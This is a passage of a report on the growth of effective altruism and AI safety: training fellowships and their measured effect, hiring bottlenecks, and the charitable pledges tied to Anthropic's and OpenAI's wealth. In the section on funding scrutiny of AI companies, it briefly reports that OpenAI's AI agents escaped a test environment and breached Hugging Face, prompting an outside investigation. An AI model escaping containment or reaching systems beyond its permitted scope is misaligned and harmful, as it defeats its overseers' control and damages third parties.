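Stanford students started MATS in 2021 as a part-time project. By August 2026 it had trained more than 527 researchers, according to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* (2026). Fellows work for ten weeks or more with a mentor from an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute, and some stay for another six months. In the winter 2027 cohort, each fellow will receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power, and free housing and food. Its main donors include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

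MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that the summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then moved from two cohorts a year to three. The acceptance rates below are 120 places divided by the number of completed applications given in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, so they are upper limits for the earlier, smaller cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Acceptance rate |
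|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | at most 10% |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | at most 14% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | at most 8% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | at most 9% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 5% |

In summer 2026 a language model rejected applicants who were clearly unqualified and graded the rest. For experimental research, the largest track, the score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

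MATS adjusted each applicant's mark for research skills by how closely their experience matched the project: they kept the full mark for a direct match, 85% of it for experience in a neighbouring area and 60% for experience further away. Mentors ranked the roughly 600 applicants who reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers.

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its fellows from before 2025 still work in AI alignment and that 10 per cent of its fellows have co-founded organisations. Its website now gives 75 per cent as the share still working in alignment among all fellows from before 2026. This lower figure includes people who finished recently and may still be looking for work, so it does not show that results got worse.

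### BlueDot Impact and GovAI

BlueDot grew out of reading groups at Cambridge University in 2021. It reports that it trained about 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. Its courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours. It has raised $71 million, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. Much of the rest probably arrived in 2026.

BlueDot Impact says that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, or about 14 per cent, had full-time jobs in AI safety. The two shares may differ because many people start a course without finishing it, and because BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. The figure of nearly 1,000 is hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 1,100 people in the field, unless almost all of them have taken a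 BlueDot course or BlueDot counts many jobs that McAleese does not.

Policy fellowships are much smaller. The Centre for the Governance of AI had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025, split between London and Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to give career advice on many others. In March 2025, it announced that it would put its active effort into AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking), which it said companies could plausibly build by 2030 (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). In January 2026, it changed the timeframe to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before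 2030.

80,000 Hours said in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would keep its older material online but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and do less to build the effective altruism community. It accepted that those areas would become more neglected. The change could matter a good deal for effective altruism, since 59 per cent of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

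80,000 Hours had already grown quickly before the change:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTE) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Costs ($ million) | 3.2 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Applications for career advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Jobs advertised | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |

80,000 Hours had 50 staff by early 2026. Its first long video about AI drew 8.9 million views, though the team had expected at most 50,000, according to its *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*.

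Reaching more people has not produced suitable candidates at the same rate. Advisers held fewer calls in 2024 than in 2022, although applications had risen by two-thirds. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on advertisements and sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back because these attracted too few promising people for the money. Its *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 employers. At the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates had come through the 80,000 Hours job board, but the board was also sending more weak applicants than the year before.

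### Why outcome figures overstate the effect

A programme's effect is the share of its participants who end up in AI safety minus the share who would have done so anyway. If 80 of 100 fellows take AI safety jobs and 60 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme has added 20 people to the field.

A high share of participants would probably have joined AI safety anyway, because programmes choose people who are already heading that way. Under MATS's scoring formula, for example, an applicant with unrelated experience can score 20 points out of 100 lower than an equally skilled researcher from the mentor's field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, first read about the dangers of AI in 2015, studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and was doing that work on a grant before joining MATS in 2023. Hobbhahn would very likely have worked in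 AI safety without MATS, but told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it. Counting only the careers that MATS changed would leave out its role in creating Apollo, which may be a larger effect than its effect on any single career.

Surveys add another bias, since successful alumni are more likely to answer. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. Of the 106 people in its results by cohort, about 95 per cent said they worked for an AI safety organisation, although MATS's own commentary puts the shares at 50 to 80 per cent or more. If a share *r* of all alumni reply, *p* is the share of them in the field and *q* the share among everyone else, then:

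true share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

If 40 per cent of people reply to a survey and 95 per cent of those give a particular answer, the true share among everyone surveyed could be anything from 38 to 98 per cent. MATS treats its survey results as an upper limit on its impact.

The definition of "working in AI safety" also matters. In December 2024, MATS checked on 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension earlier that year and counted 61 per cent as working full time on AI safety. But only 6 per cent (two people) had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a PhD and 17 per cent had not found employment.

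### Estimates of what would have happened anyway

BlueDot made the most detailed attempt to measure how many participants went on to work in AI safety, using applications, a survey and online profiles from its 2022 course on AI alignment. The course accepted 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 each. BlueDot found that 18 of those accepted already worked in AI safety at the time, and 123 did about two years later. Of the 105 who moved into the field, 85 had wanted to do so before the course. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not have joined without it.

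The headline result is therefore 36 per cent of participants, but the course determined whether people joined at all for about 6 per cent. Counting only this smaller group raises the cost per person from about £1,200 to £7,500. BlueDot says that it also helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner, which has some value, but less than adding a whole career. The estimate depends on what people wrote about their plans before ChatGPT made AI a much more popular subject. Without the course, some of the 20 might have become interested later, and some of the 85 might have given up.

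In a rougher calculation, 80,000 Hours estimates that BlueDot's courses account for nearly 100 careers, assuming they made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in the field 10 per cent more likely to join. That assumption is close to BlueDot's own result, in which 20 of 123 people (16 per cent) would not have joined without the courses.

80,000 Hours also has a headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. It ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and knows of 24 hires that these searches influenced, or about one for every 20 searches.

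Coefficient Giving asked 329 people in 2023 to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one project that its field-building team funded.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| MATS | 2% |
| The online course that BlueDot ran | 2% |

Bergal, who works on that team, warns that the team found some respondents through organisations it funds, and that people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was asking. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and BlueDot were new and small. They still suggest that groups and advice often shaped people's plans before they were admitted to a fellowship.

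None of these estimates compares participants with similar people who did not get a place. MATS could make this comparison, since roughly 480 applicants reached the last stage in summer 2026 without getting an offer. Some of them will have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would measure the effect of MATS and not of fellowships in general.

### More fellows than the field can absorb

A simple model shows how far the reported outcomes can apply to all fellowships. If *F* people complete fellowships in a year, *o* is the share to subtract because people do more than one, *p* is the share of the rest who get jobs, and *d* is the share of the existing staff *S* who leave, then:

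net growth = *F* × (1 − *o*) × *p* − *d* × *S*

The table starts from 2,300 fellows and 1,100 existing staff, which leaves only *o*, *p* and *d* to be set. Of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine main fellowships, 139 had attended more than one, so the table subtracts a fifth of the 2,300 fellows to avoid counting people twice, leaving 1,840. There is no good figure for departures, so the table shows two assumptions.

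| Share of fellows who get jobs | Growth if 10% of staff leave | Growth if 20% of staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,362 people (124%) | 1,252 people (114%) |
| 50% | 810 people (74%) | 700 people (64%) |
| 25% | 350 people (32%) | 240 people (22%) |

The AI safety field grew by 26 to 39 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, and the same growth would now add about 290 to 430 people a year. If 10 per cent of staff leave each year, this requires only 22 to 29 per cent of fellows to get jobs in the field, even if nobody joins by another route. If every fellowship matched MATS, where 80 per cent of fellows go on to work in AI safety, the field would more than double in a year.

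Growth may well have been faster in 2026, when funding rose sharply. Many fellows also go into PhDs, independent research or university posts that McAleese's count mostly leaves out. But the gap is so wide that either most fellows do not get jobs at AI safety organisations within a year, or those organisations are growing several times as fast as before.

The supply of mentors limits how many people these programmes can train more than the supply of applicants does. MATS had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio, admitting all 600 finalists would have taken 500 mentors, and McAleese counted only about 600 technical staff in the whole AI safety field.

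Money seems less of a constraint on training. Giving all 2,300 fellows MATS's winter 2027 stipend and computing allowance would cost about $100 million, before housing and staff. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Employing 80 per cent of the 1,840 at an assumed $300,000 each would cost roughly another $440 million a year, which is less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

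Supervising the 1,472 newcomers would be harder. They would outnumber the existing staff, and if one in five existing employees could manage people, each of those managers would have to take on nearly seven newcomers. On these figures, a shortage of jobs with adequate supervision limits growth more than a shortage of applicants or money does.

A fixed number of jobs would weaken estimates of what training programmes add, because a fellow who gets a job may displace another candidate. The field then gains only the difference in ability between the two. 80,000 Hours argues that this difference is often large, because the few people employers want tend to receive several offers.

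### Which people are in short supply

Interviews with employers support the idea that supervision is scarce. John Teichman of MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many had money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they took only people who could work independently from the start. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on staff numbers. The sample was small and included few policy groups. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found a similar demand for people who can lead their own work.

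Others think these programmes train too many researchers of any kind. The estimates for 2026 imply nearly seven research fellows for every fellow in another kind of work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy institute that received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few from qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it. Bergal argues that many recent recruits to research and policy organisations would do more good by starting or joining groups that train others. Bergal funds such groups and so has a stake in the argument, but Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that too few people do this work.

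*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that leaders struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. But the leaders thought one to three years of policy experience was enough, which suggests that some of these gaps could close fairly quickly.

Founders may be even scarcer. Muehlhauser (2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want to see. That may partly reflect how strictly funders judge applications.

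The shortage of experienced people may also come from how the field hires. Several participants in the discussions behind *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that senior professionals could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that the judgement needed for senior jobs takes years to develop. Yet *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. If both accounts are right, employers could fill some senior posts faster by asking for less prior involvement in AI safety.

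AI may reduce the demand for junior researchers. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer people for routine technical work within two to five years, and said that senior engineers benefit much more from AI tools because they notice bad code. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal replied that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work in less than a year, so training them is still worthwhile even if AI advances quickly.

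MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. It also wants to fill more than 40 posts within a year, and BlueDot plans to grow from 20 staff to 50, so both will compete for the experienced organisers whom the rest of the field is struggling to find.

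## The wealth of AI company founders, staff and foundations

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its founders, its employees and the company itself had promised shares worth about $250 billion at that price to charity or the public good. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth perhaps another $200 billion. By comparison, Todd estimated the total wealth committed to effective altruism in 2021 at $46 billion. But nobody has reserved the new money for effective altruism or AI safety, and most of its owners either cannot give it away yet or have not said when they will.

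### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

The Anthropic founders' pledge is the largest and least binding part of this money. All seven say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge that an Associated Press report carried by KSL valued at $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing with the American securities regulator, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the listing and keep more than $18 billion, or over 98 per cent of their stake.

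Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of its stock, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $70 billion at the listing price. This is more definite than a personal promise, but Anthropic still controls the money because the fund is a company it owns outright, as The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* explains. The fund can give to non-profits or pay people directly, but it cannot finance political campaigns or lobbying. Its first commitment is $200 million for research on how AI affects workers. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

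Anthropic's board can add another 2 per cent of its shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent. The first threshold is $124.50 a share, at which another 2 per cent would be worth about $42 billion. The share price closed above that threshold on 4 December.

Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and about half of them take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. Anthropic adds three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The technology site TechCrunch estimates the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.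 These estimates imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares would come from longer-serving staff.

Anthropic employees also gain influence over the company by pledging to charity. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that staff hold special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. These shares pay nothing but carry votes on certain questions about how the company is run.

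TechCrunch valued the shares at about $95 each, and its total of $156 billion excludes the founders. The table revalues every part at the listing price and at the closing price on 4 December.

| Part | Shares (million) | At $83 ($ billion) | At $126 ($ billion) | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,350 | 112 | 170 | Voluntary and revocable |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 107 | Assigned, but Anthropic owns the fund |
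| Employees' pledges | about 240 | 20 | 31 | Depends on employees keeping them |
| Company match | about 560 | 46 | 70 | Reserved, but due only when employees donate |
| **Total** | **about 3,000** | **about 250** | **about 380** | |

The total is about 17 per cent of Anthropic's shares, including stock options and shares set aside for staff. Anthropic itself puts the proportion devoted to the public good at roughly 20 per cent.

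### A stock that moves with the share price

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). By 4 December they had closed at $126, and the value of the promised shares had risen from about $220 billion to $380 billion. That increase was nearly 80 times the $2 billion that organisations for effective giving raised or granted in all of 2025.

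Earlier valuations of the founders' pledge also varied with the price of Anthropic's stock. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price. The pledge is now worth about $170 billion, more than four times its value nine months ago, although the founders have promised the same 80 per cent throughout.

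Comparing valuations of the whole company can also mislead. The usual figure of $1.5 trillion at listing includes stock options, unvested shares and shares reserved for future grants, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The 13.2 billion shares that existed were worth $1.1 trillion. The German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) uses this narrower measure for its figure of $1.66 trillion on 4 December. The share price had risen by 52 per cent by then, but comparing $1.66 trillion with $1.5 trillion suggests a rise of only 11 per cent.

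Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some existing shareholders can sell sooner, in a first release of up to 303 million shares on 15 December. Finding buyers should not be the main obstacle once the restrictions end, because investors traded almost 380 million shares on 30 November alone, and a tenth of the shares promised by founders and employees, including the match, is about 215 million. But a long fall in the share price before spring would reduce the value of the donations before most employees could make them.

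### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's money is in a different legal position because the foundation already owns its shares and cannot keep them for private use. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate held in July 2026, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's donors together had perhaps $400 billion in charitable assets, roughly half of it the foundation's. Half would be $200 billion, or 23 per cent of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March (Ruwitch, 2026).

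That valuation is old, and OpenAI has no public share price from which to update it. The company has postponed its own listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the delay was to address safety concerns. In early December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. The foundation's stake could therefore be worth much more or much less than $200 billion.

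The foundation does not have to spend its assets quickly. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.5 per cent of its $200 billion. It is currently a public charity, but Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5 per cent a year, or $10 billion on assets of that size.

### Ransohoff's estimate of yearly giving

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much this wealth would add to American philanthropy. Ransohoff put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, and assumed that they would give away 10 per cent a year:

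$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

The asset figure still holds. At the listing price, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match are worth $178 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's $200 billion makes the total $378 billion. At the price on 4 December, the total is about $470 billion. The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced after the essay appeared, would raise that to nearly $580 billion.

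The payout rate is much harder to defend. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger, said that even wealthy people have tended to give 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. American private foundations must pay out 5 per cent. Donor-advised funds hold money that donors have given to charity but not yet assigned to particular charities, and Berger's impression was that they pay out about 20 per cent on average. The table applies these rates to Ransohoff's figure for assets, to half that figure and to double it, and gives the results in billions of dollars a year.

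| Assets | 1.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185 billion | 2.8 | 9.3 | 18.5 | 37 |
| $370 billion | 5.6 | 18.5 | **37** | 74 |
| $740 billion | 11.1 | 37 | 74 | 148 |

Estimates of annual giving vary thirteenfold across the range of payout rates and fourfold across the range of assets. Ransohoff noted that giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. With assets of $740 billion, that would require an annual payout rate of about 13.5 per cent.

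Reich's comparison is a little unfair, because the rates of 1 or 1.5 per cent are what rich people give from all their wealth, while Ransohoff's 10 per cent applies only to money already meant for charity. But the founders can revoke their pledges, so the money is still part of their wealth. One can instead use the listing price and apply a different rate to each kind of owner. Founders would give $1.7 billion a year at 1.5 per cent of the pledged amount, and the OpenAI Foundation would give $10 billion at 5 per cent. Employees' gifts and the match would supply another $13 billion if they all went into donor-advised funds that paid out 20 per cent. The total would be $25 billion a year, or $16 billion if the OpenAI Foundation stays at $1 billion.

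Ransohoff's $37 billion figure also covers only one year. If donors give away a tenth of their assets every year and the rest earns nothing, yearly giving falls to $24 billion in the fifth year and $14 billion in the tenth. For yearly giving to stay at $37 billion, the remaining assets would have to grow by 11 per cent a year.

Berger accepted Ransohoff's inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates but stressed that both inputs depend on two volatile companies and that the early years are the hardest to predict. He said that new giving of $40 billion a year would equal the giving of about five Gates Foundations but add less than a tenth to total American giving. It would roughly replace the foreign aid that the American government cut in 2025.

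### How much might reach effective altruism and AI safety

The best reason to expect a substantial share is Anthropic's many links to the movement. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Anthropic employee Amanda Askell have signed Giving What We Can's pledge, according to Transformer, though Dario Amodei denies being part of the movement. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, also a co-founder, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic.

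There is less evidence about ordinary employees. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. They were a small, self-selected group, as Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that much of the employees' money would go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety. Early employees probably hold far more stock than recent ones, so their views will affect where the money goes more than a survey of the whole staff would suggest.

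Other gifts and pledges have gone elsewhere. The American treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, separately from the Public Benefit Fund. It has also committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, according to The Next Web. Some employees give to political candidates who support AI regulation, and counts of charitable grants would not include those donations.

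When asked how far new donors would defer to existing organisations such as Coefficient Giving, Berger expected "well under 50 percent". He expected the OpenAI Foundation, which has about half the money, to make its own decisions, and some of the other donors not to listen to existing organisations at all. He also expected historically large increases in giving to AI safety, but gave no percentage.

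Even a small share of these donors' giving could transform AI safety. If Anthropic's founders and employees hold half of Ransohoff's $370 billion and a tenth of their giving goes to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year at a payout rate of 10 per cent. That is about as much as Manifund expected from all the field's main funders together in 2026. At a payout rate of 1.5 per cent, the field would receive $280 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. The share of a tenth is an assumption, as no survey of the donors' plans exists.

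### Whether to spend before the money arrives

Many charities could not use a sudden increase in funding well, because they need time to hire, test programmes and build up supplies. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the cash, so this year GiveDirectly secured investment in a supply chain that could deliver many more of the phones it offers for about $15.

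Donors can also prepare by giving sooner. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that if large sums are about to reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own money does more good if given before that money arrives. How much to give early depends on how likely the new wealth is to arrive, as a simple model shows. Suppose a donor has $10 million to give to one cause over two years. Other donors are giving it $2 million this year, and next year they will give $20 million if the new wealth arrives and $2 million if it does not. Suppose also that each doubling of a year's total does the same amount of extra good.

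| Chance that the new money arrives | Best amount to give this year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million |
| 50% | $6.7 million |
| 100% | $10 million |

Even with a 50% chance that the new donors will appear, the donor should keep back a third of the money, because next year's need would be severe if they didn't. The model leaves out the benefit of giving a charity time to grow, which would favour spending more this year.

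Coefficient Giving reasoned similarly when it committed $1 billion to GiveWell, partly in response to the prospect of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". It described the commitment as a one-off surge, so GiveWell will need other donors to keep granting at the same rate.

Another reason the money might move quickly, according to Reich, is that many people at AI companies expect AI to create great abundance within 10 or 20 years. If they are right, charities will have less use for money later, and donors who want to prevent a catastrophe must also act before then. People who believe this should spend much faster than earlier philanthropists did.

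The historical record is less encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks that AI's dangers and promise should give these donors more urgency, but says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and have too many options, but he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, pointed out that people's values can change and that nobody can enforce a pledge like Giving What We Can's. The 75 per cent discount that Todd applied to Founders Pledge would cut the founders' $112 billion to $28 billion.

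Even money that donors have irrevocably given may take years to reach a working charity. Reich's main concern was donor-advised funds, which financial advisers are marketing to Anthropic's staff. The donor gets the full tax benefit at once, the law sets no minimum payout, and the firm that manages the account earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Berger replied that these funds pay out much faster on average than foundations must. Reich pointed out that some accounts can sit idle even when the average is high. If one of two equal accounts pays out 40 per cent and the other nothing, the average is 20 per cent. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a company that earns money from donor-advised funds, says people who work in AI are already giving.

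Large sums are also hard to spend well. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give highly effectively, spend everything within their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff. He thinks they can usually have only two of the three. Donors can avoid this trade-off by giving through an organisation like Coefficient Giving, whose staff do the research for many donors at once. Reich also suggested giving a large share to GiveDirectly, because cash transfers can absorb far more money than most programmes without requiring new institutions.

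The sceptics' points are strongest against preparations that a charity cannot easily reverse, such as hiring permanent staff to be paid from gifts that nobody has made. In 2022, FTX's grantees suddenly lost money they had been promised. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has large revenues from real products, and Kaufman noted that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the company later failed. But a charity that budgets for gifts it only hopes to receive would still be at risk. Investments like GiveDirectly's phone supply are safer because they are useful even if the charity does not grow.

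### Paying for scrutiny of AI companies

AI safety groups face a further difficulty because some of their new donors may own shares in the companies the groups examine. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November.

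Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a Facebook fortune, so that investigation did not depend mainly on AI wealth. (Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said they had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.) The Next Web argues that the next round of funding will depend on AI wealth, so a sharp fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just as the need for checks grew. It is hard to dispute that the budget would shrink. It is less certain that the need for checks would grow, since a fall in share prices could also mean that AI was advancing more slowly than investors had expected.

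Non-profits funded by Anthropic's employees would risk losing their independence even if share prices kept rising. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do the reviews. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, though he trusts most of the employees to honour their pledges.

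Donors could also shape the field by choosing which groups to fund. Groups that test models or do alignment research are more likely to attract donations from Anthropic's staff than groups like PauseAI, which wants to halt the company's main activity. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving turns down many groups for other reasons, so the refusal alone does not establish the motive. Donors could favour the same groups without bad intentions, because many of them share a view of AI risk with the researchers they would fund.

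Some groups restrict which donations they accept. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

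Berger responds that somebody has to pay for safeguards before governments are ready to. He told the news site Semafor that governments move more slowly than philanthropy, that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". He also said that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His case for philanthropy over self-regulation is good, but it does not settle what to do when the philanthropists' wealth comes from the companies under review. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders who can correct its blind spots. As Transformer points out, new donors can do that only if they don't leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

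## What drove the growth and what slowed it

The wealth and decisions of a few donors explain most of the growth in funding for both effective altruism and AI safety. The number of people grew for more reasons. Friends, books, career advice and paid recruitment brought people into effective altruism, while progress in AI seems to have drawn most of the recent newcomers to AI safety.

Nobody has run an experiment to separate these causes. The best available evidence is the order of events, accounts that name the donor behind a change, and comparisons between measures that a cause should affect and measures that it should not.

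### A few donors and the price of their shares

The evidence is clearest for money, because grant records identify the donors. In 2023, for example, Coefficient Giving's cut accounted for the whole fall in GiveWell's total. Other donors gave slightly more, which suggests that the fall did not reflect a general loss of interest.

The effects of the donors' wealth and their decisions are harder to separate. Share prices affected how much these donors could give, and the donors' priorities determined who received it. Technology shares fell shortly before Coefficient Giving cut its support for GiveWell, but its 2018 decision to limit that support came partly from a change in priorities. In 2025 its total giving rose by more than half, while its contribution to GiveWell barely changed.

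Money for building the movement is just as concentrated. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which advises donors, found that three core funders supplied 82 per cent of it between 2021 and 2023.

The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) suggests that so much of the money came from technology fortunes because the philosophy lets rich people see their wealth as a step towards a better world. It cites Sam Bankman-Fried, who admitted after FTX collapsed that talk of altruism had made his pursuit of wealth look noble. This may explain some donors' interest, but not that of the largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who was already a billionaire when the movement got its name.

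### How people first hear of effective altruism

The movement's own surveys include a question about where people first heard of it. The figures for 2022 come from *EA Survey 2022*, except the one for Astral Codex Ten (a blog on science and reasoning), which comes from the 2024 results.

| Source | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 13.1% | 12.7% |
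| Astral Codex Ten | 4.4% | 8.4% |

How people first hear of effective altruism has changed a great deal since 2014, when 39 per cent of survey respondents named the forum LessWrong and at most 5 per cent named 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 survey, about a quarter of the most recent joiners had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours.

These shares depend partly on who advertised the survey. Excluding respondents referred by 80,000 Hours lowers the organisation's 2024 share from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. The same correction for Astral Codex Ten lowers its share to 4.6 per cent, so its apparent doubling may only mean that more of its readers took the survey.

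Among people who named a book as their introduction to effective altruism, the most common books were MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (30 per cent) and Singer's *The Life You Can Save* (21 per cent). Half of those who named a podcast cited Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. News coverage of the FTX scandal introduced hardly anyone to the movement; three of the 65 people who named an article mentioned such coverage.

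Rethink Priorities also classified 1,196 written answers by whether the movement's own outreach had played a part. Of these, 31 per cent described active promotion, such as an advertisement or a talk. In another 24 per cent, the respondent had come across something effective altruists had made, for instance while searching for career advice. The other 45 per cent involved no outreach. These figures understate the effect of outreach if the friends who passed on the idea had learned of it through outreach, and overstate it if some people would have found the movement anyway.

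Personal contact seems to matter more for keeping people than for recruiting them. Among highly engaged respondents, 61 per cent said that contact with other effective altruists had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27 per cent of the less engaged. Some of that gap must come from engagement leading to contact, since people who go to conferences meet more effective altruists.

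### Did people follow the money?

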